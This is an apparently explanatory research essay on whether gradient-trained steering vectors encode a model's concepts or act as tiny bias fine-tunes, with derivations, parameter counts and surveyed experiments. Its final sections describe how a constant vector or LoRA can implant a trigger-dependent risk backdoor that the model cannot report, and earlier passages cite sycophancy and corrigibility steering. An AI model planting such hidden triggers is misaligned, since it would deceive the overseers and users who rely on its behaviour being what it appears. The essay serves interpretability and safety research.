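# Do steering vectors learned by gradient descent encode a model's concepts, or are they very small fine-tunes?

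## Steering vectors obtained by averaging and by gradient descent

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations to change the text it produces. The model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same. Researchers commonly get a steering vector in one of two ways. They can average the model's activations on examples that have some property and subtract the average for examples that lack it. Or they can train the vector, starting from zero or random numbers and adjusting the entries by gradient descent until the model's outputs change as wanted.

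Averaged and trained vectors have the same number of entries and go into the same place in the model, so it's natural to treat both as estimates of the direction the model uses for a concept. A trained vector can also be described as a very small fine-tune, since it is a set of a few thousand parameters fitted to a training objective. Which description fits better is an empirical question, and it matters to anyone who hopes to learn about a model's concepts by inspecting vectors trained on it.

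### The residual stream and where the vector goes

A transformer, the kind of network used in almost all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The width d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

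Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. The vector at a token position is therefore the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This sum is called the residual stream. Layers "read" from the stream by applying one linear map to it, and "write" to it by applying another linear map to their result before adding it. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

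Because everything in the stream is a sum, one more term is easy to add. Let h be the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. Steering makes the replacement

h ← h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering factor, sets the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The later layers then compute from the shifted stream exactly as they would if an earlier layer had written αv into it. The same v goes in whatever the prompt is, and in that respect it behaves like a bias term.

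Some researchers add v at every token, some only after the user's prompt, and some only at a few tokens inside the prompt. They can also collect the activations used to build v at a different position from where they add it, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two positions.

### Contrastive directions

A vector built by averaging is a contrastive direction. With N pairs of examples, where xᵢ⁺ has the property and xᵢ⁻ lacks it, the formula is

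v = (1/N) Σᵢ ( h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻) )

and h(x) is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position when the model processes x. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, for instance one about love and one about hate. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. Both members of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the final answer letter, A or B, with one letter standing for the behaviour of interest and the other for its opposite. The question itself was identical on both sides, so the subtraction should remove most of what had nothing to do with the behaviour.

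The resulting vectors changed free text as well as multiple-choice answers. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B with the sycophancy vector added called it a great idea. With the vector subtracted, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat. The effect varied across behaviours. On test questions for the 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes and correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector to the same model slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

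Strict pairing is convenient but not essential, since the mean of the differences equals the difference of the two means. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built a refusal vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests that were unmatched. Either way, the procedure needs only forward passes through the model, and no step checks what the model goes on to write.

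### Learned vectors

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, criticized averaging on that last point. In one of their examples, a character has found buried gold and can either claim it secretly (option A) or tell the authorities. The researchers appended answer A to the question, added the contrastive vector for wealth-seeking, and let Llama 2 7B continue, but the model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth. The activation at the answer letter evidently predicted the following text poorly, and Cao and colleagues instead trained the vector on the text directly.

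The simplest way to do this uses the ordinary language-modelling loss. Take a prompt x and a target text y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, that shows the wanted behaviour. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target under the steered model:

L(v) = − Σₜ log p( yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ; h ← h + αv )

summed over all the training examples. It is small when the steered model gives the target text a high probability. At each step the optimiser computes the gradient of L with respect to the entries of v and moves v a little way against it. All the model's weights stay frozen, and only v is updated. In most work α is a constant that the researcher picks, often by trial and error after training, although Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train it together with v.

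It helps to see what the gradient consists of. Since the same v enters at every steered position, the chain rule gives

∇ᵥL = α Σₚ ∂L/∂hₚ

where p runs over those positions. Each term measures how the loss would respond to a small shift in the residual stream at position p, and the response comes entirely from the layers above. A learned vector is thus an accumulation of these sensitivities, rescaled somewhat by whichever optimiser the researcher uses.

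Training steering vectors by gradient descent is older than contrastive steering. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, froze the smallest GPT-2 and trained a separate vector for each sentence in a set taken from films, books, news and Wikipedia. The model had to produce the whole sentence from only the vector and a start-of-text token. They scored the result with BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences and has a maximum of 100. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 of 12 scored 100. Vectors added at the embedding layer scored 34, and those added just before the output matrix scored 7.

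Subramani and colleagues started from the hypothesis that the model already contains the information needed to produce a sentence, and the word "extracting" in their title reflects that. But GPT-2 is unlikely to have had a ready-made direction for each line of film dialogue. One could equally describe the vector as a code that gradient descent found and the frozen upper layers could decode. Subramani and colleagues found that the vectors rely on the model's knowledge of language and do more than naively compress the sentence, but such a code would also rely on that knowledge.

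Later work mostly trains one vector on many examples, so that it has to capture what the examples share. For *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used 72 example responses for each of 500 concepts. Researchers have also replaced the language-modelling loss with other training signals:

- Preference pairs: Cao and colleagues trained v to raise the probability of a response that shows the behaviour relative to one that shows its opposite, and randomly flipped the sign of v during training so that −v would have the reverse effect.
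- Reward: Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, let the model attempt maths problems and trained one vector per layer on nothing but whether the final answer was correct.
- Size of the change in later activations: Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, specified no target behaviour, and trained a vector of fixed length at an early layer to alter the activations at a later layer as much as possible.

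The reward signal is the sparsest of these, and it still goes a long way. With vectors alone, Sinii and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of grade-school maths problems from 0.6% to 73.8%, against 78.9% for reinforcement learning on all the weights. (A base model that scores 0.6% is probably failing in part to give its answers in the required format, so not all of that gain is reasoning.)

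Training steering vectors is now routine in several fields. Wu, Yu and colleagues at Stanford work on better training objectives in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025). Bao and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Ant Group, work on where to apply the vector and how to set its strength. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, at the University of Maryland, train vectors for refusal to study how they act inside the network. In speech recognition, *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) describes vectors that start at zero and are trained for 500 steps on a frozen recogniser to improve its accuracy for particular groups of speakers.

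### Measures and tools

The norm of a vector, written ‖v‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The effect of steering depends on the length of αv relative to the residual stream it is added to. Mack and Turner expected short vectors to do nothing and long ones to produce gibberish, but for most prompts they found a range in between where the text changed and stayed fluent. Random vectors of the same norm usually did little more than reword the original answer, so length alone does not explain the effect.

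Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their norms, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). To interpret a measured value, one needs to know the typical size of the cosine between two random vectors. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives it. If two random vectors have length 1, the axes can be rotated so that one vector lies along the first axis, and the cosine is then the first entry of the other vector. That vector has d entries whose squares sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of an entry is 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same baseline for models with widths from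 2,560 to 4,096, which gives values from 0.020 down to 0.016.

A modest cosine can be far above the calculated chance level and still mean little. At a width of 4,096, a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero, but only 0.25% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Even a cosine of 0.3 corresponds to only 9%. The chance level also assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is doubtful in a real model. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. If two otherwise unrelated vectors both lie in the same 100 dimensions, their typical cosine is 0.1 rather than 0.016.

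The logit lens is a way to read an internal vector as words, by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final state of the residual stream, and seeing which tokens score highest. This skips the layers between the vector and the output, so the result can mislead when those layers transform the vector. Sinii and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own use of the method.

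A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and people or other language models can label many of the features from the text that activates them. Researchers can use a feature's direction as a steering vector, or use the dictionary to break another steering vector into labelled parts.

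LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a method of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix and trains a small addition to it. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension is its rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 1 adjusts 8,192. At rank 1 the addition is baᵀ, and for an input z it contributes the vector b multiplied by the number aᵀz, so the direction is the same for every input and only the multiplier varies. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image-generating models, describes this as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

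### The puzzle

A contrastive direction is computed from activations the model produced at a given layer while processing text, so it depends only on that layer and the ones below it. Nothing in the formula ensures that later layers use the difference. Gradient descent adjusts a learned vector v using gradients passed back through the layers above, toward whatever shift makes the target text more likely. No term in the loss requires v to resemble any activation the model has produced.

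The two procedures could still find the same direction. If the model has one direction for refusal, and its later layers respond to that direction more than to others, gradient descent may well find it because it lowers the loss fastest. But the later layers may respond just as strongly to many other directions, including some that no prompt would ever produce, and then minimizing the loss would not favor the model's own direction. Sinii and colleagues adopt the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. Their accuracy figures cannot test that assumption, because a vector that produced the same answers by acting on the later layers in some other way would receive the same reward.

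## What the two readings claim, and why every steering vector is a bias term

Calling a learned vector a concept direction involves several claims, and so does calling it a very small fine-tune. Some of these claims can be true together. For example, a vector may have the form of a parameter update and also point along the direction the model uses for refusal. Evidence for one description is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other, and the claims have to be separated before an experiment can test them.

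### What "encodes a concept" could mean

The concept reading rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents properties such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in its activation space. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch made the hypothesis precise. One of their definitions concerns output words and connects to probing, which trains a linear classifier to detect a property, while another concerns input contexts and connects to steering. Park and colleagues linked the two with a "causal inner product", a rule for measuring lengths and angles that generally differs from the ordinary dot product used in cosine similarity. A direction that detects a property can therefore correspond to one that steers it without the two being parallel in the usual sense.

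Ostermann and colleagues themselves rely on something weaker, namely that adding vectors at some points in the network has predictable effects on behaviour. A vector can meet that condition even if the model never uses its direction for anything. The stronger statement, that a vector v encodes a concept, could mean any of the following:

- The direction is active when the concept is present. Ordinary activations, with no steering, have a larger component along v when the text involves the concept.
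- People can read the concept off the vector, for instance from the tokens it favours or from labelled features.
- The vector works through the circuits (the attention heads and feed-forward units) that the model uses when the concept comes up in a prompt.
- The vector generalises as the concept would. A vector trained on flattery about essays should also affect flattery about business plans.

A contrastive direction automatically passes the activity test on the examples that produced it. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations on the two sets of examples and v = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the difference in mean dot product with v is vᵀ(μ⁺ − μ⁻) = ‖v‖², which is positive. For a learned vector w, the corresponding difference, wᵀ(μ⁺ − μ⁻), can be positive, negative or close to zero.

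A vector can have one of these properties without the others. A contrastive direction can reflect a real difference in activations and still fail to steer the text, as in the buried-gold example. A learned vector could also favour readable tokens only because training raised their probability, without affecting the computation that normally leads to them.

### What "acts as a very small fine-tune" could mean

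The fine-tuning description includes at least three claims. The first is that adding the vector is the same operation as changing a parameter. The second is that the training loss determined the vector's contents, so a different loss or dataset for the same concept would give a different vector. The third and strongest is that training added something the model lacked.

Some evidence already suggests that the loss matters. Wu and colleagues trained vectors for the same 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with three different objectives, and scored the steered text from 0 to 2 on a mix of concept, instruction-following and fluency. Vectors trained with their own objective, RePS, scored 0.892, those trained with the ordinary language-modelling loss scored 0.788, and those trained with the preference loss of Cao and colleagues scored 0.217. This spread would be hard to explain if training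 with each objective had recovered the model's single direction for each concept, although differences in the vectors' lengths or in training settings could account for part of it.

Whether a vector adds something new is harder to test, because a model that fails at a task may still succeed occasionally. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* uses 146 prompts for particular arrangements of objects, all of which an image generator had failed with three different random seeds. With a fourth seed, the unsteered generator succeeded on 14.9% of them, and constant vectors raised that to about 78%. The generator could therefore occasionally produce these arrangements before steering, which a single failed attempt per prompt would have hidden.

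### Adding a vector is changing a bias

The claim about form has an exact answer. The feed-forward part of a layer ends in a linear map called the down-projection, which multiplies its input z by a matrix W and may add a bias b, a constant vector set by training. The stream leaving the layer is then

h_out = h_mid + Wz + b

where h_mid is the stream just after attention. Now add αv to the output of the layer at every position:

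h_out + αv = h_mid + Wz + (b + αv)

The right-hand side is the output of an unsteered layer whose bias is b + αv. The equality is exact and holds for every prompt, v and α. A developer could write the new bias into the weights file and distribute the result as an ordinary modified model. Many current models, including the Llama family, have no bias at this point, so b is zero and steering adds a bias that the architecture lacks. Sinii and colleagues call their trained vectors "layer-wise biases".

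Ostermann and colleagues agree that steering is a way of adapting a model, but they class it separately from parameter updates because it is local, reversible and leaves the weights unchanged. These properties are convenient, but while the vector is on, the steered model computes the same function as a model with αv added to its bias. Subtracting αv from the bias restores the original model exactly, so that edit is reversible too.

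### Where the identity needs care

A bias acts at every token position, but many steering methods do not. Bao and colleagues, for example, add their vectors only to the prompt tokens. No single bias can reproduce this, because the model would have to process the prompt with the bias b + αv and then switch back to b for the generated tokens. The model processes those tokens with its original weights, so the vector affects them only through attention to the altered prompt positions. Steering that starts after the prompt requires switching from b to b + αv.

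The amount added also has to be constant. To suppress a concept during training, Wu and colleagues use the vector w in a different way:

h ← h − ( max(0, hᵀw) / ‖w‖² ) w

This removes the component of h along w if that component is positive, and otherwise leaves h unchanged. The direction of the change is fixed but its size depends on the input, so it is not a bias. Steering toward a concept, by contrast, adds a multiple of w, which is drawn at random during training so that w works at a range of strengths. Each strength corresponds to a bias, so training w trains a line of biases at once.

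Where a bias sits inside the layer also matters. If a bias c enters before a nonlinear function φ, as in W φ(Uh + c), raising c by a constant changes the output by an amount that depends on h, so this edit is not equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the stream. A bias on the attention output does add a constant to the stream, but it does so before the same layer's feed-forward network, so it corresponds to steering in the middle of the layer. Gemma 2 normalises the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network before adding them to the stream, which rescales any bias on the down-projection by a factor that varies with the input. In that model, the bias equivalent to a steering vector has to come after the normalisation.

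### The gradient comparison with BitFit

Researchers fine-tuned biases alone before most of the work on learned steering vectors. BitFit, published in 2022 by Elad Ben Zaken, Yoav Goldberg and Shauli Ravfogel, trains a model's bias terms and freezes everything else. Wu and colleagues say steering vectors are similar to BitFit but argue, in an appendix, that the two receive different gradients, so training explores different directions.

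Their argument goes as follows. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream after a given layer. As shown earlier, a steering vector w added there with strength α receives the gradient αg. For BitFit they put a bias b inside the layer, so that y = Wh_prev + b and h = h_prev + f(y), where h_prev is the incoming stream and f stands for whatever the layer does to y before adding it. They state the gradient as

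∇_b L = Wᵀ J_fᵀ g

with J_f the matrix of derivatives of f. Since Wᵀ J_fᵀ is generally not a multiple of the identity matrix, they conclude that the two gradients point in different directions, and that the BitFit update can only move within the column space of that matrix.

The factor Wᵀ looks like a mistake. The bias enters y directly, so the derivative of y with respect to b is the identity, as Wu and colleagues themselves write one step earlier. The chain rule then gives

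∇_b L = J_fᵀ g

and Wᵀ would appear only in the gradient with respect to the incoming stream h_prev. With the correction, everything depends on f. If the bias comes before a nonlinearity, J_f varies with the input and the gradients do differ, as they argue. If the bias is on the last linear map of the feed-forward network and the result goes straight into the stream, f is the identity, and BitFit's gradient is g. That is the steering gradient up to the factor α.

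So the lemma distinguishes steering from BitFit for biases deep inside a layer, but not for the bias on the feed-forward output projection, which is one of the two examples Wu and colleagues give. In most architectures, training that bias alone is the same optimisation problem as training a steering vector after the same layer, apart from the step size.

### Two frameworks for steering, LoRA and weight tuning

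Two papers from 2026 extend the comparison from biases to weights. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe an intervention on any linear map in the network by

h_out = (W + m₁ΔW) h_in + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. Ordinary weight tuning changes both W and b. LoRA changes only W, by a low-rank ΔW. Steering leaves W alone and sets Δb to v. The change to the output is then m₁ΔW h_in + m₂Δb for weight tuning, m₁ΔW h_in for LoRA and m₂v for steering. As algebra, this establishes that steering is the special case of a weight-and-bias update in which the change does not depend on the input. Whether the three methods behave alike in practice is a separate matter, and Xu and colleagues ran experiments on it.

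They trained all three kinds of intervention on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using data on psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts, and added a contrastive direction for comparison. Then they varied the strength m and measured preference and utility on pairs of answers, one answer with the concept and one without. Preference is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability, a stand-in for whether the model still gives a sensible answer of either kind. For every method, preference rose roughly linearly at small m, then levelled off. Utility peaked near m = 0 and fell in both directions.

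Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that normal activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that the later layers decode activations less reliably the further steering pushes them off it. They model preference as

(am + c) D(m) + k

where a depends on how well the added change aligns with a preference direction, and D(m) is a factor that decays at large strengths. Averaged over datasets, this curve fitted each method with an R² between 0.94 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). The contrastive directions scored 0.98 and 0.97 on the two models, and the learned vectors 0.96 or 0.97. But D has three free parameters on each side of zero, and a, c and k bring the total to nine. Nine parameters can fit a great many smooth curves, so I'd give the fits little weight as evidence for the surface. They do show that the response to strength fails to separate learned vectors from averaged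 ones.

Effectiveness separates them clearly. On the psychopathy task, both unsteered models scored 50%. Contrastive directions brought this to 53% on Gemma and 55% on Qwen, whereas vectors trained with the ordinary language-modelling loss scored 97% on both, and LoRA 100% and 99%. In results, then, the learned vectors were much closer to LoRA than to the contrastive directions with which they share a form. (The comparison is not perfectly matched to the formula. Xu and colleagues trained the weights and LoRAs on the down-projection but added the vectors to the residual stream, which in Gemma 2 are not interchangeable places.)

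Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, start from fine-tuning and ask which shift in activations would have the same effect as a given weight update. The feed-forward network in Llama, Gemma and Qwen computes

FFN(h) = W_d ( φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h )

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Write p = W_g h, q = W_u h and z = φ(p) ⊙ q. If the input h shifts by a small Δh, the output changes, to first order, by

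W_d [ φ′(p) ⊙ q ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(p) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

If the weights change instead, the output changes by

ΔW_d z + W_d [ φ′(p) ⊙ q ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(p) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ]

The bracketed parts have the same structure, except that one has W Δh where the other has ΔW h. The extra term ΔW_d z comes from the down-projection and has no counterpart when the shift is applied before the network. A shift applied after the network can supply this term directly, which Adila and colleagues take as a reason to steer there.

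The terms ΔW_g h, ΔW_u h and ΔW_d z all vary with the input, so the shift that imitates a weight update has to vary too. A constant vector can provide only the part of that shift that is the same for all inputs. Most of what Adila and colleagues call steering is instead a small adapter that computes its shift from the current activation.

This also explains why the place of insertion matters so much in their results. In a Llama model they measured, the feed-forward output made up only 40–70% of the magnitude of the whole layer's output. An adapter that computes its shift from the feed-forward output alone misses what arrived through attention and the residual stream, so they place theirs after the layer has added everything together. For a constant vector, that particular choice makes no difference:

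h_mid + (FFN(h_mid) + v) = (h_mid + FFN(h_mid)) + v

Moving a constant from after the feed-forward network to before it does make a difference, because the constant then passes through φ.

Adila and colleagues also prove that weight tuning and adapters can produce different functions. They simplify a layer to x + W₂F(x), keep F fixed, and allow either a change to W₂ or a linear adapter applied to the whole sum. Tuning W₂ can rescale F(x) but leaves x unchanged, while the adapter multiplies x and W₂F(x) by the same matrix. If x is a single number and the layer computes x + ReLU(x), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, then neither method alone can produce 2x + 3ReLU(x), but the two together can. The result depends on keeping F fixed, and it concerns adapters that depend on the input, so it gives no reason to doubt that a constant vector is a bias update.

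Their experiments include a version with one constant vector per layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, it matched full fine-tuning on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, with 86.6% against 86.4%. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, it scored 39.7% against 44.0% for full fine-tuning, and a rank-1 adapter scored 40.7%. The gap was larger for Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, where the model evaluates nested list expressions and the constant vectors scored 65.3% against 77.1%. Adila and colleagues caution that their equivalence is local and first-order, and may break down for large changes. Steering vectors used in practice are often long enough to cause such changes.

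### How few parameters

Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, a residual stream of width 4,096, and feed-forward networks with an inner width of 14,336. For these widths, the size formulas of Xu and colleagues give the following counts.

| Trainable part | Numbers to train | Share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One down-projection matrix with a bias | 58,724,352 | 0.73% |
| Rank-4 LoRA on that matrix | 73,728 | 0.0009% |
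| One steering vector at each of 32 layers | 131,072 | 0.0016% |
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 0.00005% |

A single vector has only one trained number for every two million in the model, but it still has room for content that has nothing to do with the model's concepts. At 16 bits each, 4,096 numbers take up 8 kilobytes, about as much as 1,300 words of plain text. The 768-number vectors of Subramani and colleagues could each hold a whole sentence. A vector's size limits how much training can store in it, but doesn't show that the vector can only select a behaviour the model already has.

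### Does being a bias rule out being a concept?

A learned vector is a bias term, and therefore a trained parameter, but it doesn't follow that it is a fine-tune rather than a concept. The derivation of the identity doesn't depend on where v came from, so it also holds for a contrastive direction for refusal, the direction of a labelled feature from a sparse autoencoder, or a random vector. If being a bias term ruled out encoding a concept, no direction in any model could encode one.

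Any change to an output bias adds a vector to the model's activations, including a change learned in ordinary fine-tuning. So the fact that v is in the same space as the model's concepts does not make it one of them.

In normal use, the strength of a concept in the residual stream varies with the text. A steering vector is a bias term, so it adds the same amount whether the request is about explosives or bread. It carries no information about the input and therefore can't represent whether the concept is present. Its direction could still be the concept's direction, but to check that, researchers have to look at how unsteered activations vary along it.

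### Constant additions with varying effects

Nor does the constancy of v imply that its effect is the same everywhere. Let F(h) be the output of the layers above as a function of the stream at one position, with everything else held fixed. For a small addition,

F(h + αv) − F(h) ≈ α J(h) v

where J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of F at h. If F were linear, J would be constant and steering would shift the output scores by the same amount for every input. In a real network J changes with h. Consider a single unit that computes ReLU(s), and suppose the vector raises s by 3. An input with s = −5 still gives 0. With s = −2 the output goes from 0 to 1, and with s = 1 it goes from 1 to 4.

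Attention makes the effect depend on the prompt in another way. Each position forms a query and compares it with a key from each earlier position j, and the scores determine how much information it takes from each. Leave aside normalisation and position encodings, and suppose the steering vector adds the constants δq to every query and δk to every key. The score for position j becomes

(q + δq)ᵀ(kⱼ + δk) = qᵀkⱼ + δqᵀkⱼ + (q + δq)ᵀδk

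The last term is the same for all j, so it cancels in the softmax that turns scores into weights. That leaves δqᵀkⱼ, which depends on the prompt, so a constant vector can redirect attention toward whichever earlier tokens have a certain kind of key. If the vector acts only at some positions, δk varies with j and the last term no longer cancels. This is one reason prompt-only steering computes something different.

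In the image-generation study, 188 constant vectors made a frozen generator much better at rendering requested text, although the requested words changed with every prompt. Most of the improvement disappeared when the image tokens attended to keys and values computed from the text without steering, with everything else kept the same. The vectors had changed what the image tokens took from the text, and the frozen model supplied the words. Constant vectors in language models can also create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger.

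A behaviour that depends on the input is therefore compatible with both readings, just as the bias form is. The open claims come down to questions that experiments can answer:

- Do unsteered activations vary along the learned vector when the concept comes and goes, and is its cosine similarity with the contrastive direction well above the level for unrelated vectors?
- Do repeated training runs, or different losses for the same concept, arrive at the same vector?
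- If two different vectors produce the same outputs, does any further evidence favour one as the model's own?
- Do the logit lens, sparse autoencoders or explainer models recover the concept from the vector alone, without access to the training data?
- Does the effect pass through the same attention heads and features as when a prompt invokes the concept?
- Does the vector carry over to situations outside its training data in the way the concept would, and does −v produce the opposite?
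- Can the unsteered model already produce the behaviour, with a suitable prompt or many samples?
- When researchers fine-tune a model's weights in the ordinary way, how much of the resulting change is itself a constant vector?

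## Fine-tuned models whose change amounts to one added vector

Ordinary fine-tuning changes weight matrices, which usually changes the residual stream differently for each input. But in some fine-tuned models the change is nearly the same for every input, and adding a single vector to the original model reproduces most of the effect of training. Such a vector often changes the model's answers to questions far from the training data, which is hard to explain unless the later layers already responded systematically to its direction. However, researchers have also found that training can write a random direction into a model.

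### A rank-64 LoRA that writes in one direction

In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model answers a question from information that no single training example states. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 12B, using four tasks that other researchers had designed:

- Risky or safe choices: the model learns to pick the risky option every time (or the safe one) in invented scenarios, without labels for which is which. The test asks the model about its own attitude to risk.
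- Risk backdoor: the model learns to choose riskily when the prompt contains a trigger and safely otherwise. The test asks whether it has such a backdoor.
- Locations: the model learns distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and known cities. The test asks for the city's real name and for facts about it.
- Functions: the model learns to predict the outputs of a Python function whose name is a random six-letter string. The test asks for a description of the function in words or code.

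The LoRAs had rank 64 and modified the feed-forward networks, either in all layers or only in the down-projection of a single layer. Training a single layer was enough, and often worked better than training all of them. The best layer was 22 for risk, 2 for the function 3x + 2 and 15 for Tokyo. With LoRAs in all layers, the model failed almost completely at the functions and locations tests, probably because it overfitted the training data.

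A LoRA on one down-projection adds one vector at each token, so its whole contribution is easy to record. Wang and colleagues recorded it at 40 positions: the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of a passage unrelated to the training data, about Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. On the three tasks without a backdoor, nearly all of the 780 pairwise cosines had an absolute value close to 1. A rank-64 LoRA can add vectors in 64 independent directions, and if it had used them evenly, the typical cosine would have been about 1/√64, or 0.125, in absolute value. Instead, the added vectors lay almost entirely along one direction in both texts.

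The LoRA could still be adding a different vector at each token, because two outputs with a cosine of −1 push in opposite directions and the amount added could vary. To check, the researchers extracted a single vector from the LoRA's outputs, either by taking their first principal component (the direction in which they vary most) or by scaling each output to length 1 and averaging. They set the vector's length to the LoRA's average output along that direction. On the functions task, adding this vector in place of the LoRA worked about as well in early layers, but the results varied more and the vector generalised worse. A constant vector therefore accounted for most but not all of the LoRA's effect.

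### Vectors trained from scratch

Wang and colleagues then trained a vector directly, without the LoRA. They added it to the feed-forward output before Gemma's normalisation step, where a trained bias would go, but only at certain tokens. For the risk tasks, this was the last token before the model's answer. In the function and location tasks, they added it only at the codename's tokens, so the vector works rather like a new meaning for an unfamiliar word. On all three tasks without a backdoor, the trained vectors did at least as well as the LoRAs.

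To explain this, they offer a "fuzzy hypothesis" that the original model already represents the concept behind the training data, and that circuits for many different tasks use that representation. Training a LoRA or a vector would then push the activations toward that representation, which would affect all the circuits that use it. That would explain why a vector trained on choices between gambles also changes the model's answer when someone asks whether it likes risk.

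Logit lens results give the hypothesis some support. For the safety vector extracted at layer 22, eight of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words for reduction or caution, including "lowering", "cautious" and a Chinese word for "decrease". At layers where the risk vectors steered less well, fewer of the top tokens made sense. The vectors trained from scratch were somewhat less readable than the extracted ones but still had many relevant tokens.

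Outside the risk task, the readings made no sense. The top tokens for the Tokyo vector included "teger", "URI" and "engender". The highest score on that list was 0.072, compared with 0.08 for the safety vector, so a reader couldn't tell from the scores which list is meaningful.

### Five training runs, five vectors

On the locations and functions tasks, an obvious candidate for the model's own representation is the average of the activations on many uses of the real name, such as "London", minus the activations on "City 12345". Wang and colleagues call this the naive vector, and it also gave good test results in early layers. If training finds the representation the model already has, the learned vector should point in a similar direction.

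On the functions task, the learned and naive vectors had very low cosine similarity, and a vector learned for one function was no closer to that function's naive vector than to those of other functions. Five training runs on the same function, differing only in random seed, also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other.

The hypothesis can absorb some of this disagreement. Suppose each run finds a shared direction c plus a leftover nᵢ that has no bearing on the task:

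vᵢ = c + nᵢ

If the leftovers have equal length and are perpendicular to c and to each other, the cosine between two runs is

ρ = ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖n‖²)

and the cosine between any one run and c is √ρ. With ρ = 0.2, for example, each run would have a cosine of 0.45 with the shared direction, and the average of five runs would have a cosine of 0.75 with it. Leftovers are quite likely in this experiment. Each vector began as a random vector of length 1, and the researchers used no weight decay (a penalty that shrinks parameters), so any part of the starting vector that does not affect the loss could survive to the end.

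The naive vector cannot be c. If it were, each learned vector would be closer to the naive vector than to the vectors from other runs, and closer to it than to the naive vectors of other functions. So if the runs share a direction, it differs from the one the model uses when it reads the real name. Alternatively, the runs may share no direction at the layer where the vector is added, and different vectors may lead the later layers to the same result. Averaging the vectors from several runs and testing the average would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

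The evidence for and against the hypothesis also comes from different tasks. The readable vectors are about risk, while the runs disagree on Python functions. Gemma very probably has a general representation of caution that many circuits use, but it may well have nothing comparable for the function 3x + 2.

### A constant vector that responds to a trigger

For the backdoor task, the vector went in at the last token and was the same whether or not the trigger was in the prompt. Even so, on new examples of the kind used in training, the steered model chose riskily with the trigger and safely without it almost every time. (It could not report the backdoor. On that test both the vector and the LoRA scored below the original model.)

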